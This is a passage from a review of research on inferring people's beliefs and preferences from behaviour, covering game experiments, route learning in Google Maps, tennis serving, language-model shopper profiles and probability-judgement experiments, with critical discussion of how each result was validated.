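Labels for what players knew raised accuracy from 69.2% to 84.0% when the network trained from scratch. With the smaller sets of labels, though, that network did worse than one with no labels, so forcing a network to use human concepts helps only if they are the right ones. The 84.0% figure comes from only 15 test recordings. The knowledge labels came from the experimenter's notes, which an observer learning from ordinary life would not have. The observer kept a map of each player's supposed beliefs, but the researchers scored only its predictions of where players would go.

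### Planting a false belief

Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2023), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, checked inferred beliefs against a known answer. Teams of three searched a similar building and could leave numbered markers to tell each other what was in a room. Two players received a key in which marker 1 meant "no victim" and marker 2 meant "victim". The third player's key swapped these meanings, and nobody told the players that their keys might differ. The program had to infer which player had the swapped key.

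The program tracked what appeared on each player's screen and which markers they placed. If a player put down marker 1 just after seeing a victim, the program raised the probability that this player had the swapped key. It assumed that a player notices every victim on the screen and remembers it for about five seconds. Since players could talk to each other, it also allowed for the possibility that the team had agreed to use one key, even if it was not a player's own.

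Across 52 missions, the program identified the right player 65% of the time when tested on missions held out from training, compared with 33% for guessing. On another 12 missions, the program was right on five (41%) and human observers were right on four (33%). Soares and colleagues describe the program as comparable to human observers, but the observers did no better than chance.

Many of the errors came from players who rarely used the markers, or who used them in ways the program did not allow for. One player used marker 2 to keep track of rooms with rubble to clear. The program counted this as evidence for the swapped key because no victim was nearby.

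The planted key provides better ground truth about beliefs than most studies with people have, but it is imperfect because the researchers knew which key each player had received, not what the player believed ten minutes later. A player who worked out from a teammate's remark that the keys differed would no longer have the false belief, but the scoring would still count them as having it. *MindCraft* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021) instead collected data on what pairs of players believed about the world and about each other while they worked together, which makes it possible to follow such changes.

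### Separating poor perception from reluctance to move

Players in these studies could usually see what was in front of them, but in many perception experiments, researchers also need to infer how well the person can see. Someone who follows a moving dot sluggishly may be unsure where it is, or may not think keeping up is worth the effort. Inverse rational control and inverse optimal control are closely related methods for distinguishing these explanations.

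*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) defines a rational agent as one that acts optimally according to its own model of the task, even if that model is wrong. The agent solves a partially observable Markov decision process, which may differ from the one the experimenter designed. The observer assumes that the agent understands the task's basic structure, then infers the parameters of the agent's model, such as how reliable the agent believes its senses are and how large a penalty it assigns to each movement.

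The paper applies this to a virtual-reality task from neuroscience, in which a "firefly" flashes on the ground and the player steers to where it was. Two players might both stop short for different reasons. One thinks they are moving 25% faster than they are. The other knows their speed but stops at the near edge of the rewarded area, 1 metre from its centre, to save effort. The first stops 2 metres short of a target 10 metres away and 4 metres short of one 20 metres away, while the second stops 1 metre short of both. A single trial might not distinguish them, but trials at several distances would.

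The researchers first train a controller that can act optimally under any combination of numbers, so they don't have to solve a new planning problem for each one. The observer then looks for the combination that makes the recorded movements most probable. Like ToMnet, the method does most of its computation in advance.

A 2020 paper with the same title tested this approach on a simulated agent and recovered the agent's reward and its assumptions about the task. It left real behaviour for later work. The simulation was a necessary check, because a method that fails there cannot succeed with people. But the simulated agent was rational in exactly the sense the method assumes, so the test could not show how the method performs on people who are not rational in that sense.

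A separate measurement of the same person offers a stronger check. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Dominik Straub and Constantin Rothkopf, 2022) analysed recordings of people who used a cursor to follow a moving target. Earlier analyses of such data counted some of the variability in people's movements as uncertainty about the target. This made people's perception look worse than it did in traditional tests, where they make a long series of simple judgements about what they see. When Straub and Rothkopf also modelled movement errors, people's wish to avoid effort and their beliefs about how the target moved, the estimates of perception came closer to the traditional ones. The estimates of how much people wanted to avoid effort are harder to check, because no standard test measures this.

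### Players with goals of their own

Experiments with people can reveal behaviour that the designer of a simulated agent might not think to include, such as marking rubble with the sign for a victim. People's errors can also be systematic. Some players, for example, crashed because they acted as if the game were slower than it was.

Payoffs do not fully determine what players want, however. Carroll and colleagues removed games with uncooperative players, whom they suspected of testing the program's limits. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers a cook who dislikes onions and wants to make only tomato soup. A program trained with a population of partners did not respond to the cook's moves towards tomatoes, and it added onions, producing mixed soups that earned nothing. Researchers can exclude players who pursue a goal other than the one the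 payoffs set, but an assistant in someone's home has to infer the person's goal.

Experimenters also give the observer a lot of information about the situation. Soares and colleagues gave their program the contents of both keys and specified that exactly one player had a different key. They point out that an observer of a real team may not know in advance what kind of misunderstanding to look for.

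Participants also had little at stake. Zhang and colleagues paid theirs an average of $19.46 an hour to make virtual soup, and the victims in Minecraft were coloured blocks. A player who walks past a less injured victim gives up 10 points and can try a different strategy next time. Because a real rescuer who does this may be leaving someone to die, rescuers might search more cautiously than players or refuse to walk past anyone.

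## Inference from behaviour recorded outside the laboratory

Drivers, shoppers and professional athletes leave records of choices that matter to them. Researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning to such records since at least 2008. They have mostly inferred preferences, and have usually tested these preferences by checking whether they predict people's choices.

### From taxi routes to Google Maps

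Ziebart and colleagues developed their maximum entropy method in 2008 to model taxi drivers' routes. To keep such a problem small, researchers can take a few candidate routes from existing software and learn which of them drivers prefer. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) attribute this approach to Ziebart's team and explain that they rejected it at Google because the software returns only about five routes, which often don't include the one the driver took.

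They searched the whole road network instead. In their Markov decision process, each of the 200 million states is a stretch of road and each action is a turn. They trained the program on 110 million trips and tested it on 10 million others from different dates in the same two-week period. The average drive covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 stretches of road.

To make the computation manageable, Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and learned a separate reward for each, which let many computers work in parallel. They also simplified the map by merging any stretch of road that had only one exit with the next stretch, since the driver has no choice to make there. They split junctions with many exits into several with fewer, which left fewer blank entries in the tables. Merging and splitting together made training 2.7 times faster and hardly affected accuracy.

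The largest conceptual change was to the planning. Ziebart's method works outward from the destination, one stretch of road per round, so a long trip needs many rounds. Barnes and colleagues start with the best route from every point, which ordinary route-finding software calculates quickly, and then apply the soft Bellman equation for only H rounds:

V₀(s) = total reward of the best route from s to the destination

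Vₕ(s) = log Σ exp(r(s, a) + Vₕ₋₁(s′)), for h = 1 to H

Here s′ is the stretch of road that turn a leads to. The modelled driver chooses by softmax for the next H turns and takes the best route after that. Setting H to 1 gives Ramachandran and Amir's choice rule, and removing the limit gives Ziebart's. In the earlier example, where a driver can take a direct road or one that splits into two equally good branches, the driver takes the direct road half the time if H is 1 and a third of the time if H is 2 or more.

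A horizon of 10 turns gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than Ziebart's method. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may weigh all the nearby alternatives and approximate the rest of the journey. The evidence for this is slight, because the choice rules performed almost equally well. With the most detailed type of reward, the new method matched 50.3% of drives in nine test cities, compared with 50.1% for Ziebart's method and 49.9% for Ramachandran and Amir's. The p-values for the new method's lead over the next-best method were 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers, both above the usual threshold of 0.05, although Barnes and colleagues call the lead statistically significant.

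Learning a reward also made the result practical. A policy would need separate instructions for every destination, whereas a reward needs one number for each turn, which Google can store and ordinary route-finding software can use for any trip.

### What a gain of 16–24% measures

Barnes and colleagues compared their program with a baseline that picks the fastest route, adjusted by hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. They report relative increases of 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as mopeds in the share of trips where the program's first choice exactly matched the traveller's route. For driving worldwide, that share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. The two-wheeler figure comes only from the nine test cities.

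A route fails this test if it differs from the traveller's by even a single side street. Barnes and colleagues also measured overlap, the number of stretches of road that two routes share divided by the number that appear in either. Average overlap for driving worldwide rose from 69.1% to 72.1%, a relative gain of about 4%. Many of the new exact matches may therefore have replaced routes that were already close.

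The results from the nine cities show where the improvement came from:

| Reward used to choose the route | Exact matches, driving | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time with hand-set penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned weights on road features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network using road features | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Separate learned number for every stretch of road | 49.3% | 54.1% |
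| Neural network plus the separate numbers | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Weights on features such as distance and road type express general preferences and account for less than half of the gain. The rest comes from giving every stretch of road its own reward, which is why the full model has 360 million parameters. Some of these rewards correct errors in the observer's map more than they describe drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, and the program gave it a large positive reward. In Spokane, posts blocked a road that the map marked as drivable, and the program gave it a large negative reward.

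This improves the routes but reveals little about any one traveller. The program learns one reward per region from anonymised trips, and Barnes and colleagues mention personalisation only as a possible next step. Where tastes within a region differ, that single reward may not describe any traveller well. Rewards learned in one region also worked less well in others, which could reflect local differences in tastes or in the roads and the map.

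The trips also came from people who had turned on the app's navigation. Some presumably followed its directions, so their routes partly reflect what Google was already recommending. The model also treats predicted travel times as the times drivers expected, so a driver who avoided a bridge because they wrongly believed it was always jammed would appear to dislike the bridge itself.

### Forecasting the response to a new tax

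The Google test involved predicting what people would do on the same roads on other days. Economists often use the same mathematics to predict behaviour under conditions that nobody has recorded, which is harder. Gillingham and colleagues' study of car taxes in Denmark is an example.

According to Rawat and Rust, the study modelled the ownership and trading of cars in equilibrium, where supply matches demand. Equilibrium matters because a tax on new cars also affects used ones. If new cars become cheaper, some people who would have bought a used car will buy a new one, and owners of used cars will get less when they sell. A model of individual buyers that held used-car prices fixed would miss this effect.

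Rawat and Rust compare such simulations to crash tests because a government can use the simulations to find out what a policy would do before trying it on the public. Their account of the Danish forecast mentions no comparison with later car sales. To test the forecast directly, Denmark would have to adopt something like the simulated taxes, and researchers would have to separate the effect of the taxes from everything else that changed, such as fuel prices and the car models available.

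Some forecasts depend less than others on which reward the observer chose. A tax mainly changes what each option costs, and in the lunch example every reward that fitted the old behaviour gave the same prediction for a price rise. But a large tax cut takes prices well outside the recorded range. The forecast then relies on people responding to those prices as they do to the smaller differences they face now, which a close fit to past purchases cannot establish.

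### What tennis servers believe about their serves

Most studies of recorded behaviour assume that people's beliefs are accurate. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) instead took professional players' goal as known and inferred their beliefs. They used the Match Charting Project, a database in which volunteers record professional matches shot by shot. The records include whether each serve went to the receiver's left, right or body, but not its speed or spin.

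In tennis, one player serves throughout a game, which goes to the first player to win at least four points with a lead of two. Anderson and colleagues gave the server a payoff of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. To choose a direction, the server needs beliefs about two probabilities: that the serve will land in, and that the server will win the point if it does. On a second serve, where a miss loses the point, the chance of winning the point with direction d is:

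V(d) = P(in | d) × P(win | in, d)

The server then chooses by softmax, where α again sets how reliably the server picks the best option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a second serve to the left lands in 90% of the time and wins 60% of those points, so V is 0.54. A serve to the right lands in 95% of the time but wins only 50% of those points, so V is 0.475. The server goes left 73% of the time and right 27%.

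If α is 200, a server who knew these figures would almost never go right. Odds of 73 to 27 correspond to a believed difference of 1/200, or half a percentage point, when the real difference is 6.5 percentage points. The observer therefore concludes that the server greatly underestimates the advantage of going left. Fixing the payoff rules out an equally good explanation, that the server knows the real difference and enjoys serving to the right. The conclusion also depends on α, because accurate beliefs would explain the same choices if α were about 15. Anderson and colleagues estimated α along with the beliefs, and in the one-point-ahead version of their model it was above 100 for seven of ten server-receiver pairs.

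Beliefs could still differ for every score and every recent sequence of serves, which would require 1,788 probabilities. Anderson and colleagues had only 100 to 200 games for a typical pairing, so they assumed a pattern described by 32 numbers. They fitted these numbers to both the directions and the outcomes of the serves. The inferred beliefs are therefore as close to the real outcomes as possible while still making the server's choices sensible, much as a prior in favour of accurate beliefs would require.

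A second set of estimates used only the outcomes to measure how well each direction actually worked. Against an opponent who adapts, a server should mix directions so that each is equally likely to win. Otherwise the server could win more often by using the best direction more. Anderson and colleagues found that the directions often differed in value, and calculated how many games each player would win by exploiting the differences against an unsuspecting receiver. They do not advise players to try this, because the receiver would eventually notice and adjust.

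The table shows four of the pairings. The middle columns give the share of games that a server with the inferred beliefs would expect to win, under two assumptions about how far ahead the server plans.

| Server and receiver | Games won | Expected, if the server plans one point ahead | Expected, if the server plans the whole game | With the best choice of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 78.6% | 80.7% | 64.1% | 88.4% |
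| Nadal to Djokovic | 71.2% | 70.6% | 65.0% | 91.6% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 82.9% | 85.0% | 79.7% | 93.7% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72.1% | 71.8% | 58.4% | 86.9% |

The inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the player is assumed to plan. If Nadal plans the whole game, his serves to Federer suggest that he expects to win only 64% of his service games. If he thinks only about the current point, the same serves suggest a much more realistic 81%. Nobody asked Nadal what he expected, so neither figure can be checked against his own account. The whole-game model fitted best for only one of the ten pairings, and Anderson and colleagues reject it in most other cases because the beliefs it infers are too pessimistic compared with the results. Their argument is reasonable for players who have served to each other hundreds of times, but it depends on the players' beliefs being roughly right.

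Anderson and colleagues conclude that servers lose games mainly because they misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths, rather than because they plan badly. But in their own comparisons, the one-point model fitted the record for seven of the ten pairings about as well as a more flexible model that estimated outcomes and choices separately (p above 0.05). For those pairings, a single set of probabilities could represent both the server's beliefs and the truth. The record for these pairings may be too short to distinguish a mistaken server from a well-informed one who looks only one point ahead.

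The database also records where a serve went but not where the player aimed it. Anderson and colleagues think this is a minor problem because the three directions are broad and the players are among the best in the world. Researchers can ask players about their aims. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026), an experiment with college players, distinguishes players' stated aims from their realised and optimal ones.

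### The same sport with the assumptions reversed

Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses the same database to question whether a payoff of 1 for winning is a safe assumption, even in professional sport. He studied how much risk servers take. A risky serve misses more often, but the receiver is less likely to return it. A safer serve leads to more rallies. Franc Klaassen and Jan Magnus had found in 2009 that professionals handle this trade-off imperfectly, which they treated as inefficiency.

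Dupuy assumes instead that players choose perfectly and know their chances, but care about how they win. In his model, a server maximises:

P(win the point) + (β − 1) × P(win the point in a rally)

If β is 1, the server cares only about winning. If β is above 1, the server would rather win a rally than win with a serve that the opponent fails to return, and will serve more cautiously to get one. Dupuy's estimate of β was above 1 for 119 of 151 players, significantly so for 76, and significantly below 1 for only three.

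Dupuy estimates that without the inferred taste, servers would win about 0.4 percentage points more of their service points and 2.4 percentage points more of their matches. At the 2025 US Open, this would have raised a player's expected prize money by about $33,000, or 13.5%.

Dupuy supports this reading with interviews in which players talk about enjoying the game, and with psychological research on how people become absorbed in tasks that match their skill. He also notes that top players spend about 90% of their training time on rallies from the back of the court, even though servers win roughly 45% of their points with unreturned serves. But players might practise rallies because rallies are harder to master. And a player who overestimated the chance of missing a risky serve would also serve too cautiously, without any special liking for rallies.

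The two recent studies concern different decisions, so they could both be right. But together with the earlier work, they show that the mathematical ambiguity also arises in real data. A player who serves in a way that loses points may be choosing badly, be mistaken about the odds, or want something besides the point. Each study reached the explanation that its assumptions allowed. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need evidence from outside the match record, such as players' estimates of how often a riskier serve would land in.

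### Inferring shoppers' traits from their browsing

Online shopping offers much more detail about what a person could see when making a choice. For *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) recruited 84 frequent Amazon customers who planned to buy something in the following weeks. The volunteers shopped as usual for four weeks with a browser extension that recorded their clicks, typing and scrolling, and the contents of each page. Fifty-one of them contributed at least one usable session.

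The shoppers supplied the labels. They answered a survey about their personality and shopping habits, and could also give a 20-minute interview. After some randomly chosen actions, they saw a pop-up question about why they had taken that action. This produced 604 explanations across 28,904 recorded actions. The shopping was real, but the shoppers were volunteers who knew that researchers were watching. The extension did not record completed purchases, so a click on a button such as "buy now" counts as a purchase in the dataset.

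Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, used these records to test a program built at JPMorganChase. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, first lists the options that were on the page when the shopper acted. It then proposes reasons the shopper chose one over the others. When one shopper chose a vanilla air freshener in a tasselled ceramic holder from eight variants, it inferred that the person valued "subtle luxury and aesthetic harmony". Finally, it combines up to 50 such statements into a profile.

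Chen and colleagues call these statements beliefs, but most of their examples describe preferences or traits. A belief in the sense of the food-truck studies would be, for example, that an item was out of stock or that the cheaper brand was the same size.

Because the same browsing could come from quite different people, the program writes seven alternative profiles and has each one predict the shopper's score on a trait. It then averages the predictions with the typical score in the general population:

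score = (Σ wᵢsᵢ + κm) / (Σ wᵢ + κ)

Here sᵢ is the score predicted by profile i, wᵢ is the weight of the evidence for that profile, m is the population average and κ sets how strongly that average counts. If the weights sum to 2, the weighted average of the scores is 4.5, κ is 2 and m is 3.2, the predicted score is 3.85. When the evidence is weak, κ is larger and the prediction moves closer to m.

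### Good predictions from the wrong description

In one test, a language model had to predict a shopper's next action exactly, over 985 actions by 15 people. It was right 25.7% of the time when given the inferred profile, 19.1% with no profile, and 17.1% with a profile assembled from the person's own interview and survey answers.

The last result shows that a more accurate description of a person can be less useful for predicting what they click. Chen and colleagues similarly note that their profiles contain details of particular shopping episodes, which suit this task better than general statements about personality. The higher score therefore does not mean that the inferred profiles described people more accurately than their own answers did. The study describes holding back sessions for its test on product categories but not for this test, so some of the profiles may have been inferred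 from the same sessions they helped to predict.

For the category test, the program built profiles from 70% of each person's sessions and predicted which product categories the person would view in the rest. At least one of its top three categories was right for all 27 people, but naming the most popular categories did the same for 24. On a measure that penalises both missed and wrong categories, the program tied with a language model that reasoned step by step from the browsing record without a profile.

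The personality test compared the inferences directly with the shoppers' own answers. The survey scored five traits, such as extraversion, from 1 to 5.

| Method | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Predict 3 for everyone | 1.02 |
| One inferred profile | 0.95 |
| Published population averages | 0.84 |
| Seven inferred profiles, combined | 0.76 |
| The 46 shoppers' own average for each trait | 0.66 |

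Giving all 46 shoppers the same scores, as in the last row, was more accurate than the program's individual inferences, though this would not be possible in practice because it requires knowing the shoppers' answers. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.26, so the program may not have distinguished the shoppers' personalities at all. Using several profiles did correct a single profile's tendency towards stereotypes, such as treating every careful shopper as an anxious introvert. A single profile also produced larger errors than the published averages.

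Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 76.6% on 12 questions about shopping attitudes, but the measure gives partial credit for near misses. Answering 3 every time on the five-point scale would score at least 50%. An accuracy of 76.6% corresponds to an average error of 0.94 points, larger than the program's error on the personality traits.

### Scoring the choice and scoring the mind

The studies differ in what they took for granted, and so in what they were able to infer.

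| Study | What it assumed | What it inferred | How the researchers judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | Travellers know the usual travel times | A reward for every stretch of road | Match with routes taken on other dates |
| Gillingham and colleagues | Car owners' preferences stay the same under a new tax | Preferences among cars | The simulated effects had no direct test in later behaviour |
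| Anderson and colleagues | Servers care only about winning | Beliefs about each serve direction | Fit to recorded serves; comparison with the serves' actual success |
| Dupuy | Servers know their chances and choose perfectly | A preference for winning rallies | Whether the estimated preference differed significantly from none |
| Chen and colleagues | Choices reveal what shoppers value among the options on the page | Interests, traits and attitudes | Later choices; shoppers' survey answers |

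Only the shopping study compared its inferences with people's own reports, and those reports were about lasting traits. The tennis study compared inferred beliefs with how well the serves worked. That comparison can show that an inferred belief is false, but not that the player held it.

Choices are easier to score than the mental states behind them because the record already contains the choices. Suppose a camera films a car pulling out in front of a cyclist. A program can predict the manoeuvre correctly without identifying whether the driver failed to see the cyclist or saw the cyclist and took the risk. A safety system would need to distinguish the two cases, since a warning might help the first driver and make no difference to the second. The closest thing to labels for such momentary states in any of these datasets is the shoppers' answers to pop-up questions, but Chen and colleagues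 did not score the program's explanations against those answers in any of their four tests.

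## Why simulators are used to check inferred beliefs, and what could replace them

To score an inferred belief, a researcher has to know what the agent believed. Simulators can provide this information, but Doering and colleagues say that datasets of real-world behaviour contain no labels for beliefs. They argue that without labels, nobody can distinguish a model that infers beliefs from one that has learned behaviour patterns that tend to accompany them. They therefore call controlled simulation the necessary starting point.

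A simulator also guarantees that the agents have beliefs to infer. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that if behaviour doesn't come from beliefs and desires of the kind they simulate, what their model tries to infer is not well defined. For example, a real pedestrian may have no belief about whether the local gym is open until somebody asks.

Rabinowitz and colleagues similarly admitted that ToMnet, the observer they trained to predict what artificial agents would report, relies on two assumptions that "break down in the real world". The first is that the observer has access to other agents' beliefs during training. People learn some of each other's beliefs by talking, but much less than ToMnet received, and whether that would be enough is an open question. The second is that the observer can predict beliefs about everything. Even in ToMnet's small gridworld, fully describing where an agent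 thought the five items were took 610 probabilities at every step, and no such list could cover a person's beliefs about a town. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that a future observer might store beliefs in a compressed form and work out a particular one only when needed.

### How much of the research uses artificial settings

The clearest count of simulator use comes from a neighbouring field, research on human-AI teams. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) reviewed 54 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. Of these, 29 used an experimental or simulated set-up, 17 used commercial games, six used games or platforms built for the study, and only two took place in a setting that existed independently of the study, such as a university course. The 29 include other laboratory set-ups as well as simulations, so the share that used simulators is uncertain. Few of these experiments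 would have needed to infer a belief.

Reviews of machine theory of mind describe a similar pattern in research that uses language. Chen and colleagues write that recent work on teams of language models that track each other's beliefs remains confined to games and synthetic settings. Cuzzolin lists about 20 language tests and datasets but describes only two as drawing on existing conversations. One uses naturally occurring social discourse, and the other uses counselling sessions, emotional support and attempts at persuasion. Even with real conversations, someone has to decide what the speakers believed, and an annotator working from a transcript also has to infer this and could be wrong.

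Researchers use simulators partly for convenience. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose gridworlds because they are simple and easy to control. But the lack of labels would remain a problem even with unlimited time and money. Doering and colleagues' argument shows that an observer needs to be tested where the answer is known. It doesn't show that the test must use a simulator, and experiments with people can supply parts of the answer.

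### Choices with known evidence and known payoffs

Economists have studied beliefs in the laboratory with a simple task. Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether showed students in California two bingo cages. In cage A, two thirds of the balls carried the letter N, and in cage B half did. The experimenter chose a cage by a random procedure, such as throwing a die and using cage A on a 1 or 2. The students knew the procedure but not the outcome. They saw six balls drawn from the chosen cage, each one put back before the next draw, and had to say which cage it was.

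The experimenter therefore knows all the evidence a student has and can calculate what the student should believe. If the prior probability of cage A is one third and four of the six balls are marked N, Bayes' rule gives cage A a probability of 0.41, so B is the better choice. A student who ignores the prior would calculate 0.58 and choose A. The experimenter still has to infer what the student actually believes.

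Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, tried to infer it from the choices of 221 of these students. Leaving out a constant for any general bias towards one cage, their model of belief is:

log(b / (1 − b)) = β₁ × log(likelihood ratio) + β₂ × log(prior odds)

Here b is the probability the student gives to cage A. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the drawn balls are under cage A than under cage B. Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. A student who pays too much attention to the balls has a β₁ larger than β₂, and one who clings to the prior has the reverse. The student then chooses by softmax:

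P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(α(1 − 2b)))

In theory, enough choices identify the weights and α, provided some of the priors are close to 0 or 1. But very different beliefs can lead to almost the same choices in practice. The table shows an example from Mu and colleagues with two imaginary people.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| α | 5 | 500 |
| Belief in cage A when Bayes' rule gives 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.503 |
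| Chance of choosing A | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Belief in cage A when Bayes' rule gives 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.509 |
| Chance of choosing A | 0.991 | 0.9999 |

Person 1 has roughly sensible beliefs and chooses a little carelessly. Person 2 thinks the cages are almost equally likely whatever the evidence, but reliably acts on even the smallest difference. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to record hundreds of very easy choices and count the mistakes, but the students in California made at most 20 choices each.

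The same difficulty appeared in the real data. Mu and colleagues used two statistical methods to sort the students into three types. The largest group found by one method (49%) had beliefs that barely changed with the evidence, like Person 2's, while the largest group found by the other (51%) gave the balls about twice as much weight as the prior. Yet both methods described the students' choices similarly, and both estimated the students' chance of picking the right cage at 93% of a perfect Bayesian's.

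Known payoffs did not resolve this. Students who could win $10 for a correct answer on a randomly selected trial scored 93.5%, which was not significantly higher than the 92.3% scored by students offered no bonus. The model can estimate only the ratio between how much a student cares about being right and how erratically they choose. The experimenter knows the size of the bonus but not how much the student values it. The tennis study had the same problem, since a server's choices could reflect either mistaken beliefs or a low α. A task with known payoffs can show how good people's decisions are, but it is much less reliable for finding out what they believed.

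### Asking people for their probabilities

A researcher could ask people what they believe. The economist Charles Manski argued in 2004 that economists should measure people's expectations as probabilities instead of assuming them. Charles Holt and Angela Smith measured beliefs this way in a version of the cage task. Twenty-two people at the University of Virginia saw up to four draws and reported the probability that the draws came from cage A.

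Holt and Smith used a payment rule that rewards honest answers. After the person reports a probability r, the experimenter draws a random number p between 0 and 1. If p is below r, the person wins a prize if the cage really was A. Otherwise, they win the prize with probability p. For someone who believes b, the chance of winning is:

(1 − r²)/2 + rb

The chance of winning is highest when r equals b, but misreporting lowers it only slightly. Someone who believes 0.7 has a 74.5% chance of winning if they report 0.7 and a 72.5% chance if they report 0.9. Holt later acknowledged that people may find the procedure hard to understand. But the instructions told participants that an honest report would pay best, so they could follow that advice without working through the rule.

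Mu and colleagues reanalysed the reports and classified 45% of the people as Bayesian apart from random errors. The others gave too much weight to the prior. In a second, online version of the experiment, nobody was classified as Bayesian. The participants had all the relevant evidence in front of them, in numbers, yet an observer who assumed that their beliefs matched the evidence would have been wrong about more than half of them. People in everyday life have much messier evidence to work from.

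The reports were also noisy. When Bayes' rule gives 0.70, the model implies that about two thirds of the Bayesian group's reports would fall between 0.48 and 0.85. Mu and colleagues treat this noise as error in people's mental calculations. Some of it could instead come from turning a vague feeling into a number, in which case people's beliefs would vary less than their reports. A large set of such reports can still be used as labels to train or test an observer, although any single report is unreliable. Rabinowitz and colleagues thought that people's access to their own mental states might be good enough to train an observer, even though it is biased and noisy.

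None of these experiments shows whether people act on the probabilities they report. Holt and Smith's participants never chose a cage, so Mu and colleagues assumed they would have picked the one they rated more likely. El-Gamal and Grether's students chose cages but never reported a probability. An experiment could test this by having the same people report probabilities on some trials and choose cages on others. If a person's reports predicted their choices better than Bayes' rule did, the reports would measure something that guides action.

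### What people saw and where they looked

Asking about a belief interrupts people and may change what they think, so researchers have looked for less intrusive evidence. One approach is to track what a person could have seen. The Minecraft study with the mismatched marker keys did this, but its program had to assume that players noticed every victim on the screen.

An eye tracker could check that assumption. If a shopper never looks at the "closed" sign on a door, they can't have learned from it that the shop is closed. But a shopper who does look at the sign may still not read it, or may assume that someone forgot to turn it round. Gaze data is therefore better for ruling out a source of information than for establishing what someone believes.

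People also look towards where they expect something to happen. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe how psychologists have used these anticipatory looks to study infants and apes, which can report little of what they think. If an infant looks at the basket before Sally returns, the infant may expect her to search there. Cuzzolin describes a network that combines people's gaze and body language with video of the scene and the positions of objects. It has a separate component for each person.

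But people look at what they want or fear as well as at what they expect. A customer who glances at a bakery door might think it is about to open, or might just be hungry. So gaze, like walking, can be ambiguous between wants and beliefs, and a network trained to predict beliefs from gaze still needs labels from another source.

### Changing the evidence and predicting the response

A model of beliefs should predict what people will do when they learn something new. El-Gamal and Grether's later experiment, with 79 students in Wisconsin, provides a test. On one day the students used the original cages and saw six balls. On the other, they saw seven balls from cages where 40% of the balls in A and 60% in B were marked N. About half the students did the tasks in the opposite order.

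This change reverses what the evidence implies. From even odds, five marked balls out of six raise the probability of cage A to 0.74 with the original cages, but five out of seven lower it to 0.23 with the new ones. Mu and colleagues fitted their model only to the choices from the six-ball task, and it predicted the choices in the seven-ball task fairly accurately, including the reversal.

El-Gamal and Grether's earlier model contained no beliefs. It gave each student a cutoff for each of the three priors and predicted that the student would choose A whenever the number of marked balls exceeded that cutoff. The cutoffs can describe choices in the original task, but they don't predict choices with different cages. Predicting the reversal is therefore better evidence for a model with beliefs than fitting the original choices.

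A model can predict an average response well and still be wrong about how individuals reach their decisions, so a good prediction doesn't establish that the inferred beliefs were right. If students had formed beliefs the same way in both tasks, the fitted weights should have matched. A statistical test strongly rejected equal weights (p = 0.002), and the estimated share of students using efficient rules rose from 32% to 77%. Mu and colleagues suggest that the new cages made it harder to rely on a mental shortcut, so more students made an effort.

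Outside the laboratory, Doering and colleagues propose using disruptions whose announcement times are known. If travellers avoid a closed station only after the announcement, the timing suggests that they changed route because their beliefs changed. The researchers expect this signal to be noisy for any one person but useful across many. However, an announcement time shows only when people could have learned of the closure, not which of them did. The closure also affects behaviour directly, because some travellers reach the station and find the gates locked, so a cleaner test would change only what people know.

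### A test with a bakery on a public holiday

Suppose a bakery stays open on a public holiday when most shops close. Researchers recruit 1,200 of its past customers, who agree to share their phones' location records and receive text messages. The records cover a year of visits, including earlier holidays, and show who has recently walked past the holiday hours posted in the window.

The night before the holiday, the observer makes two final estimates for each customer: the chance that they would go if they were sure the bakery was open, and the probability that they think it will be open. In the morning, the researchers send a random half of the customers a true message that the bakery is open until four. They send the rest only its name and address, so that both groups get a reminder. The bakery is open for everyone, and the groups differ only in what the researchers told them.

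The table uses invented numbers. It assumes that everyone reads and trusts the message, and that without the message, a customer's chance of going is the product of the observer's two numbers.

| Type of customer, according to the observer | Would go if sure it was open | Thinks it is open | Goes after the address message | Goes after the opening-hours message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular who expects it to be open | 0.40 | 0.90 | 36% | 40% |
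| Regular who expects it to be closed | 0.40 | 0.20 | 8% | 40% |
| Former regular who has lost interest | 0.05 | 0.90 | 4.5% | 5% |

The last two types behave almost identically without the opening-hours message, so location records alone would hardly distinguish them. The observer predicts that one type will respond strongly to the message and the other hardly at all. Even if only half the customers read their messages, visits by regulars who expected the bakery to be closed should rise from 8% to 24%. With 400 customers of each type, a difference that large would very rarely occur by chance.

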